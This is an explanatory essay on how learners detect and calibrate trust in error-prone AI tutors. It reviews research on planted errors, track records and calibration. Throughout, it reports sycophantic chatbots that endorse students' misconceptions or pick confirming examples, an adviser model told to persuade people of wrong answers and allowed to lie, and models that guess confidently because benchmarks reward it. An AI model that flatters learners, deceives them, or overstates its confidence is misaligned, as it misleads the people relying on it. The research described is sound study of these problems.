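*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study from the same year by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve mathematics problems on an open-source tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback from a language model. In a second group, half of the feedback contained errors, in a third all of it did, and the fourth group got no feedback. The researchers measured learning gain as the improvement on two questions that learners answered both before and after each lesson.

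The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. The group with wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than learners without feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder as a result. The ratings support this, since learners judged the feedback less accurate the more errors it contained. A learner who reads a worked solution that seems wrong may recheck the steps, find the error and understand the method better. A solution with one wrong line may also contain useful steps, such as how to set up the equation.

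The researchers reported no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. This doesn't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, because two results can be similar even if only one is statistically significant. It is plausible, though, because learners who find the first few messages wrong can stop trusting the rest, but they have to judge each message if they find that some are right.

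The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues scored problems that people solved with access to the erring chatbot, so anyone who believed an error was likely to repeat it in an answer. Steinbach and colleagues tested people before and after the lesson, so someone who was misled had time to notice and recover before the second test.

The kind of error probably mattered too. Even a novice can often check at least part of the feedback on an algebra problem by doing the arithmetic. But a learner who reads a false definition of a statistical term can't check it by calculating, so she has to look it up, and she needs a reason to do that. Prior knowledge helped in both studies. In the mathematics study, learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognizing wrong feedback.

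The statistics chatbot is closer to what a student will use at home. People would soon stop using a tutor that was wrong every time, but they could keep using one that is nearly always right and makes its occasional mistakes in the same confident tone as everything else.

### A chatbot that agrees with the learner

Some errors start with the learner. If a pupil wrongly tells her tutor that x > −4 and the tutor says she is exactly right, she now has what looks like a second opinion supporting her mistake. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of sycophancy affects novices.

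The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates, most of whom had taken or were taking an introductory course in machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual faults in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one outcome as of the other. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing.

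Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions first identified what the student seemed to believe and whether it was a misconception, then passed this to the chatbot. The sycophantic version was instructed to validate the student's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct mistakes by default. The two performed about equally well on questions that didn't contain a misconception. Students wrote down their theories about the faults, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

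Bo and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0% was the faulty program's score and 100% was the score with every fault fixed. Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The latter was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but since each student used both chatbots, differences in ability can't explain the gap.

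Students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots, and acted on the replies about equally often. Whether acting on the replies helped depended on the chatbot. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received code unrelated to the real fault, and spent several more messages trying to get that code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

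The students also rated how confident they were in twelve statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. Only the less sycophantic chatbot weakened their wrong beliefs. Neither chatbot had much effect on beliefs that were already right.

In interviews, 17 of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of these saw no difference between the chatbots, and five saw a difference in something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Students rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. Several blamed their worse results on their own poor questions. This is a natural mistake, because when a chatbot follows the learner's lead, its poor answers look like the result of poor questions.

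The experiment was small, and the researchers had encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. The less sycophantic chatbot also had indirect help from a model that knew the answers, so the gap is larger than one would expect between two ordinary chatbots. Because no group worked without a chatbot, the study can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than none.

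### Why its agreement is not confirmation

In Goldman's example, a guru's view gains no support from followers who would agree with him whether or not he was right. The pupil here is in the guru's position. She states a view, the tutor repeats it, and she mistakes the repetition for independent support.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Suppose a tutor agrees with a pupil's wrong answers at that rate and always agrees with her right ones. It is then about 1.6 times (1 / 0.637) as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong. If she was 50% confident in her answer, the tutor's agreement should raise her confidence to about 61%. The same words from a tutor that agreed with only 2% of wrong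 answers should raise it to 98%, but she can't tell from the words which kind of tutor she has.

Batista and Griffiths are more interested in a subtler case, in which everything the chatbot produces is true. Suppose a learner is trying to discover a rule. Her first evidence, d₀, leaves her with a probability p(h | d₀) for each possible rule h. She picks one of them, h*, with a chance that matches its probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, that it chose because it fits h*. The learner doesn't know this, so she treats the example as a fresh piece of evidence about the true rule and applies Bayes' rule:

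p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the rules she is considering. We then average the result over every rule she might have picked and every example she might then have received. The chance of her receiving d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which is the same sum, so the two cancel and the average is p(h | d₀), her starting belief. A large group of such learners would make no progress as a whole, but each becomes more certain of her own guess as she receives more examples that fit it.

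Suppose, for example, that an algebra pupil thinks dividing both sides of an inequality never changes the sign, and asks her tutor for more examples. The tutor gives 2x > 10, so x > 5, and 7x > 21, so x > 3. Both are correct. Suppose also that she doesn't notice that every divisor is positive, treats the examples as a random sample, and would expect the sign to flip in half of all problems if her rule were false. Each example without a flip then doubles the odds in favour of her rule. After three such examples, a pupil who began undecided would be 89% sure of a false rule, even though she had reasoned well and the tutor had told her nothing untrue.

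Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 adults with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave another sequence, for three rounds. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of those who gave a final answer found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose them without special instructions, 5.9% did. The rate was similar, at 8.4%, in a group whose chatbot had instructions to confirm each guess, and participants' confidence rose by comparable amounts in those two groups.

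Another group used a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So praise may be less of a problem than the choice of examples, though the differences among the low-scoring groups were mostly too small to be sure of. Even when the chatbot was told to contradict each guess, only 14.1% of people found the rule. The random sequences did best because they didn't depend on the guess.

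A learner can test a tutor for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations of a user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic. This user easily detected frequent sycophantic errors, because the replies followed the user's own messages. Ordinary errors were harder to detect, because the user seldom had the true answer to compare them with. For example, the pupil can open two conversations and claim x > −4 in one and x < −4 in the other. If the tutor agrees both times, its agreement is no evidence that she is right. If it gives the same answer both times, she has ruled out simple flattery but not an ordinary mistake.

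Pushing back within one conversation is a poorer test. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that when students try to correct a model, it may repeat the error, or it may apologize and appear to accept the correction without fixing anything. A student who gets an apology may wrongly think that she has corrected the model.

### Where students catch errors and where they don't

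Planting errors lets researchers control what goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether learners would handle a model's own errors better. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, recorded how students handled GPT-4o's own mistakes. They taught 318 university students a short course in a subject that was new to them, game theory for 237 and Python programming for 81. Two-thirds of the students in each course could use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam.

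The model hardly ever made a mistake on the Python assignment, so the researchers had almost no chance to observe whether students would notice one. Python students could also run their code, which would have exposed many errors even to those who didn't know enough to spot them. The result shows only that beginners seldom needed to spot bad code on these tasks, not that they are good at it.

In game theory, by contrast, GPT-4o did well on the easy problems, much worse on the medium ones, and then somewhat better on the hard ones. Students filled in blanks with answers such as the outcome of a strategic game, and they had no program to check their answers. They corrected the model's wrong answers much more often on the easy problems than on the medium and hard ones.

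Even on the easy problems, most of the corrections matched a correct answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students caught a smaller share by themselves, and on the hard problems they caught almost none. Of the 158 game theory students with access to the model, the researchers classed 24 as error-correctors. One student began with the right answer, consulted GPT-4o and switched to the model's wrong one.

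Students also rejected correct answers more often on the medium and hard problems than on the easy ones, so their reliance was worse calibrated in both directions on harder material. This would be expected if they were judging answers by their own understanding, and they understood the harder problems less well. They also relied on the model more as they progressed. About a third of students took an answer directly from it, without a real attempt of their own, on the first game theory problem, and more than 80% did so on the last. The order of the problems and the 20-minute limit may account for part of that rise.

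Students who already know a subject do much better at spotting errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed four GPT-5.1 solutions, two of them wrong, to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking courses in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. The students accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected correct ones 21.1% of the time.

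These students had two advantages over Li's learners. They knew more, and Deutsch and Oca asked them only to judge whether each solution was correct. Li's learners were trying to get through a set of statistics problems, and checking the chatbot interrupted that work. A student at home is in the same position as Li's learners.

It is less clear whether experience with AI helps. In Deutsch and Oca's survey, students who used AI more often were worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In Li's study, learners with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors, and Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users. All three findings are correlations, and two of the three samples were small.

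Noticing an error does not always change how much a student trusts the source. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they took to be human or AI. The students reported mistakes five times for each kind of tutor. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually explained it away or played it down. In one case, an AI tutor accepted a wrong answer, and the student noticed only when the tutor then displayed model answers. The student called the mistake "expected" and guessed that AI "doesn't remember a lot."

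### Checking against what one already knows

Most learners in these studies had some way to judge a reply, most often by checking whether it fit what they already believed. Experts use this check all the time, and it works for them. If a chatbot tells a statistician that a larger sample makes an estimate less precise, she immediately sees that this conflicts with what she knows.

A novice learns very little from sensing no conflict between an answer and what she already knows. Suppose that an answer has an 80% chance of being right before anyone checks it. An expert would sense a conflict with 90% of wrong answers and, by mistake, with 5% of right ones. If she senses none, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 97%. Suppose a novice also senses a conflict with 5% of right answers, but with only 15% of wrong ones, which is about the rate at which Li's learners reported errors.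 If she senses none, the chance rises only to about 82%. Both would say that they compared the answer with what they knew and that it fitted.

A novice who holds a misconception is even worse off, because when she checks a tutor against her own beliefs, one that shares her error seems more reliable than one that corrects it. The same would happen to the pupil if she judged tutors by whether they agreed that x > −4. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one student was sure that a program was not overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely). The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

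Working the problem first is a stronger check than having a feeling about the answer, but it can also miss errors. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power engineering students whose instructors gave them a solution by ChatGPT o1 and asked them to find what was wrong with it. Eleven students found all three errors and seven found none. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know what to do next. Neither answer was copied from the other, but beginners and language models can make the same mistake, so a match between their answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

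Experts also miss planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos would notice the ratings that researchers had deliberately falsified. The experts caught 44% of the false ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Rating a lesson is partly a matter of judgement, so experts would probably catch more errors in algebra, but small errors are likely to be the hardest to notice in any subject.

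Learners in Li's experiment compared answers with what they knew, and the main problem was that they used this comparison to decide whether to open the textbook. A novice would do better to look up whatever is new to her, whether or not it seems odd. The pupil would look up the rule about flipping the sign, which she had never met, but not the subtraction on the line above, which she can do herself. This takes time, and most of Li's learners did not spend it even when offered a cash bonus. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes such shallow checking to overtrust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains, and looks for ways to address it.

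### Planted errors and real ones

These experiments don't show how often AI tutors are wrong. Researchers plant as many errors as they need to study, and no school would use a tutor whose feedback was wrong half the time. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a classroom trial in which human tutors checked 3,617 of an AI tutor's drafts and found factual errors in five.

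Error rates can also be far higher. Before their survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of standard multiple-choice questions, 100 times each. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. In each subject, it got eleven questions right every time, but on two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. Newer models do better. When Yi and colleagues gave their game theory assignment to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2026, accuracy on the medium and hard problems rose steadily with the models' general ability, though mistakes remained.

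How often a tutor misleads a learner depends on both its error rate and the share of errors she misses. If she misses 85% of them, as Li's figures suggest for beginners in statistics, a tutor with the classroom trial's error rate would mislead her about once in 850 messages. A tutor with GPT-5.1's error rate on the mechanics screenshots would mislead her about once in every five answers. She is equally bad at catching errors in both cases, so her justification for deferring has to come from evidence about the tutor's reliability other than her own inspection of its answers.

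## An AI adviser that was always wrong: learning from a track record

Goldman thinks a source's past performance may be the best evidence a novice has about it, and anyone who uses a tutor every evening soon has plenty of past answers to judge it by. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from such a record. In four experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, people discussed puzzles with an adviser that was right every time, half the time or never.

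### Thirty questions and five conversations

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each. Half were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. The level falls because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

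Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with "an advisor", and answered each one again afterwards. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. They could talk for up to five minutes, but in the first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and about six messages.

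The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" adviser twice and an "unhelpful" adviser never. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's answer. Jones and colleagues measured reliance mainly by how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in this last conversation.

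### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer on screen after each conversation. This is ground-truth feedback, meaning that the correct answer comes from something other than the source being judged. Participants were very unsure about their fifth question, but the adviser's record still affected how often they switched to its answer. With the helpful adviser 95% switched, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. Since about 40% would have switched by chance, many participants still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row.

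The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students got no feedback. The helpful adviser persuaded 90% of them, the mixed adviser 88% and the unhelpful adviser 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. The adviser's task was also harder than before, because the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of those who talked to the helpful adviser switched, compared with 21% for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% switched with the helpful adviser and 48% with the unhelpful one. That last difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that giving four wrong answers had reduced the unhelpful adviser's influence when students got no feedback.

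Everyone who switched in the third experiment gave up a correct answer. The participants who had seen the adviser succeed four times therefore made the most mistakes on the fifth question. They did badly by the standard of calibrated reliance, but they may have been justified, because the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, while they had been wrong on two of them despite feeling sure. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

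People without feedback noticed some difference between the advisers. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted the helpful adviser's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful adviser's 53% of the time. They also estimated afterwards that the unhelpful adviser had made more errors. Yet they followed both equally often on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That would make sense, because without an answer key a disagreement could equally mean that the participant is wrong.

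### Hints, human advisers and the truth

Some participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint with the adviser's answer and no argument, instead of a conversation. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from the helpful source and 6% followed one from the unhelpful source. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people could learn from an adviser's record without a conversation, but conversation made the adviser more persuasive whether its record was good or bad.

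The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the answer their adviser was assigned to argue for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Even when they argued for the truth, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that pupils would trust a chatbot over a physics teacher.

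Without feedback, learners who are unsure of their own answers seem to have little protection against an AI's false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer did not depend on its track record. People accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% when it was false. Nearly all of this gap came from people who were already confident in their own answers. The researchers estimate that someone only 50% sure of her answer was about one percentage point more likely to accept the AI's answer if it was true. At 90% confidence the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answers. A novice asking about something new is usually closer to 50% confidence than to 90%.

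These experiments don't measure how often a real tutor misleads people. The advisers deliberately defended wrong answers, whereas a tutor's errors are usually accidental and may be easier to expose with a follow-up question. The researchers also chose questions that people often get wrong and didn't pay participants for right answers. A student who uses a tutor for months may also notice signs of unreliability that don't emerge in five short conversations. But an adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one that is occasionally wrong, and people without feedback still failed to adjust. The difference between the groups with and without feedback is also more reliable than any single percentage, because both groups faced the same questions and the same kind of adviser.

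### A tutor that "has always been right"

People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% of them switched to its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a statistically significant rise. After a mixed record it was 55%. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance did find that a good record increased reliance on GPT-5, from 74% to 90%. But because reliance started high, it had much less room to rise than to fall.

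The experiments didn't test why people began with so much trust. The adviser wrote fluently about questions that most people found hard, and participants may have known from experience that chatbots usually get such questions right. Starting with trust can be reasonable. On Burge's view of testimony, for example, a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told until she has a stronger reason against it. But this works well only if she would find out when the source was wrong, and the participants without feedback seldom could.

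So when a student feels that her tutor has always been right, it matters how likely she was to notice its errors. She may have compared its answers with a key and found no errors, or she may just never have noticed one. Suppose the tutor is wrong 10% of the time and she notices 15% of its errors, roughly the rate at which learners reported them in Li and colleagues' statistics study. She then has a 74% chance of noticing nothing wrong in 20 answers. If she checked all 20 against a key, she would have a 12% chance of finding no errors. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

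Her impression may also depend on whether the tutor agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that when people got no feedback, their reported trust in an adviser followed how often it agreed with them rather than how accurate it was. Agreement had some effect even with feedback. Jones and colleagues controlled for this by having every adviser agree with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. A sycophantic tutor agrees far more often, and a student could easily remember it as always right.

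### How many checks a record needs

Suppose a tutor gets a proportion p of its answers wrong, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that n answers in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used this to work out what doctors can conclude when none of a small group of patients has a side effect. They set the chance equal to 0.05 and solved for p:

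p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 correct answers, this gives 4.9%. A tutor with a higher error rate would get 60 in a row right less than one time in 20, so the student can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. (The probability that her tutor's error rate is below 4.9% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what she knew about the tutor beforehand.) For more than about 30 answers, 3/n is a good approximation.

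| Checked answers, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row shows the helpful adviser's record after four conversations. On questions with two options, random guessing would match that record one time in 16. The participants who trusted that adviser must have relied partly on what they already thought of it, or on how good its arguments seemed.

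A single error changes the result a lot. If one of 60 answers is wrong, error rates up to about 7.7% remain plausible, and the student would need 93 answers with only one error to bring that limit below 5%. Even at a 5% error rate, a pupil who gets ten corrections an evening would receive a wrong one about every other evening.

The calculation also assumes that she checks the answers properly. If she relies on her own impression and notices only 15% of errors, she would need about 400 answers without noticing a mistake to rule out a 5% error rate. The 60 answers also have to be typical of those she will rely on. If she checks only easy questions, the result applies only to easy questions. Sixty copies of one exercise with different numbers are not really 60 separate tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns of the same mistake with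 software that reads invoices, where counting several invoices from one supplier's template as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A written tally would also help her, because people often don't adjust their beliefs much as results come in. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used an AI system for three tasks and got feedback after every answer. On average, they changed their estimates of its accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule recommends. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the reported estimates didn't change at all after feedback. When people did change their estimates, they changed them by about the right amount. Some of those who reported no change may have been rounding or felt that one more result hardly mattered, but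 a tally would have recorded the small changes as well as the large ones.

### New topics and new versions

Suppose the 60 answers the pupil checked were all correct, but 55 were about linear inequalities and only five were about quadratic ones. She still has a fairly good record for linear inequalities, but five correct answers on quadratics can only rule out error rates above 45%. The 4.9% figure applies to the mixture she tested and may be badly wrong for next month's homework, which is all quadratics.

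People tend to carry their trust from one task to the next anyway. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the tasks were correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy differed between them. For every ten points higher that participants estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the general mistake as a fallacy of composition, in which people see a system succeed at one narrow task and infer that it is competent across a whole field.

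Some of this generalizing is sensible, since a person who can solve quadratic inequalities can nearly always solve linear ones. Language models follow this pattern less reliably. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it solve the hard problems would trust it with the easier ones. In their survey, people usually didn't generalize between randomly chosen questions. But when they did, seeing a few answers could make them overconfident about the most capable models. This overconfidence mattered most where mistakes had serious consequences.

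Models have improved a great deal since then, but better average accuracy doesn't necessarily make errors easier to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which an AI system has the answers at scattered points and estimates those in between. Adding more points reduces the average error, but the gaps between points remain just as uneven relative to one another. A student could meet fewer errors overall and still be surprised by where they occur.

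An update to the tutor weakens the record in a similar way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old version of a model answered correctly and a new version got wrong. In one example, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 each. The older model correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, the result of counting only one weekday. Sheng and Lu tested small open models with extended reasoning turned off, so a leading tutor would probably make this mistake much less often.

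Updates can also change how a tutor behaves without making its answers wrong. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, such as producing easy-to-skim text. Most results stayed about the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. So a teacher who has checked that a tutor gives hints before solutions would need to check again after an update.

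The old record still has some value, because a new version is usually at least as good overall. The record also gives the class a set of questions with known answers. The teacher can put the same 60 questions to the new version in one sitting and find out whether it does worse on the topics they cover.

### Which subjects supply feedback

School mathematics, with its answer keys and marked exercises, comes closest to the conditions in Jones and colleagues' feedback groups. But a pupil still needs to connect her results with the tutor, for example by noting which answers it helped with. If she only sees that she got 17 out of 20, she may never learn that two of the three mistakes were the tutor's.

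Programming students can run their code and get feedback within seconds, but a program can run without an error and still give the wrong answer. Sheng and Lu describe a problem in which n cars drive one way, n cars drive the other way, and the program has to count the collisions. The right answer is n × n, since every car meets every car coming towards it. The newer model used n × (n − 1) / 2 instead. With two cars on each side, its program returns 1 instead of 4, and the computer reports no error. A student would catch this only by testing a case she has worked out herself or by using tests her teacher has written. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends giving students such independent checks, along with practice on AI output that is subtly wrong.

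Essay advice is much harder to check. Suppose a tutor tells a student to move her main argument to the first paragraph, and her essay gets a lower grade than her last one. The advice may have been bad, but the topic may also have been harder, or the rest of the essay weaker. Marking also varies. In *Marking consistency metrics*, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, estimated how likely candidates were to receive the "definitive" grade, which is based on the marks senior examiners would give. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. This is a strict standard, because more than one mark may be reasonable for an essay. Even so, a student can't reliably judge the advice from one grade, and she is unlikely to write 60 essays in a year. She can learn much more from a teacher's comments on the tutor's suggestion than from the grade.

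History falls somewhere in between. A student can look up whether a treaty was signed in 1919 or whether a politician said the words the tutor attributes to him. No answer key can settle how far the treaty caused the next war, because historians disagree about it. Grading is also less certain in history than in physics. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported that an individual exam paper's chance of a definitive grade was just over 62% in history, compared with more than 85% in physics. Sixty correct dates are therefore good evidence that the tutor will get the next date right, but weak evidence about its explanation of the war.

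## Tutors that say they may be wrong

Even a long and careful record of a tutor's accuracy gives a student only an average. If 57 of its last 60 answers were right, she can expect about one in 20 of the next ones to be wrong, but she can't tell which. A tutor that expressed doubt about its weaker answers would help, because she could accept the others and check the doubtful ones. But chatbots often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, partly because of how developers train and test language models.

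### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Some errors of this kind begin when a model first learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it has to learn each person's birthday separately. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A tutor is therefore much less likely to be wrong about the rule for reversing an inequality sign, which appears in many textbooks, than about the date of a minor battle in a pupil's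 local history project.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove these errors, and compare the results on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." Even a guess that is unlikely to be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know," and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, compare chatbots to students who haven't done the reading but raise their hands anyway.

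Some exams discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the rule in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

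which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of one point, answering pays if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points it has to be more than 75% likely, and with nine points more than 90%. A model that is 80% likely to be right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering under the three-point penalty, but lose a whole point under the nine-point one.

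How confident a tutor should be before it answers depends on who is using it. A pupil with the answer key beside her loses little from a wrong suggestion, but one revising alone the night before an exam may memorize it. Instead of saying "I don't know", a tutor that is unsure of the full answer can also give a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. For example, a model unsure of Kalai's exact birthday could have said, correctly, that it was in autumn.

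This argument explains why a model would gain by guessing. Changing the marks may not stop the guessing, though, because the model also needs a good estimate of p and has to act on it.

### What a selective warning is worth

Suppose a tutor is right 90% of the time and flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones as doubtful. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so a flagged answer has a 47% chance of being wrong (80 out of 170). Of the 830 unflagged answers, 20 are wrong, or about 2%.

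A student who looks up only the flagged answers makes 170 checks. If each check settles the question, she is left with 20 errors instead of 100. If she picked answers at random, she would have to check about 800 to do as well.

| How the tutor flags its answers | Answers flagged, out of 1,000 | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 170 | 47% | 2% |
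| 17% of answers, chosen at random | 170 | 10% | 10% |
| Every answer | 1,000 | 10% | – |

The tutor in the last row gives honest warnings, since any of its answers might be wrong. A pupil who thought chatbots never make mistakes would learn something from the first warning. But once she knows that about one answer in ten is wrong, she learns nothing new from further warnings.

A tutor's flag that it may be wrong is informative if the tutor is more likely to flag an answer when it is wrong than when it is right. The selective tutor is eight times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so its flag multiplies the odds of an error by eight. A tutor that flags everything is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers, so its flag leaves the odds unchanged.

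A hedge can sound sincere even when the answer is no less reliable than usual. "I'm honestly not certain about this one" suggests that the speaker has thought about this particular answer, but a language model can produce that sentence because its training or instructions favour it.

The same flags would seem less useful on a more accurate tutor. If the tutor were right 99% of the time and still flagged the same share of its wrong answers and the same share of its right ones, only about 7% of its flagged answers would be wrong. A student who checked ten flagged answers might well find no errors and start ignoring the flags. Yet a flagged answer would be more than 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

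### Stated confidence in current models

Researchers often ask a model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then check whether it is calibrated, meaning that the percentages match how often it is right. The calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, varies widely by task.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, one model gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Almost all of the model's answers fell in this top band. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated, although it became mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

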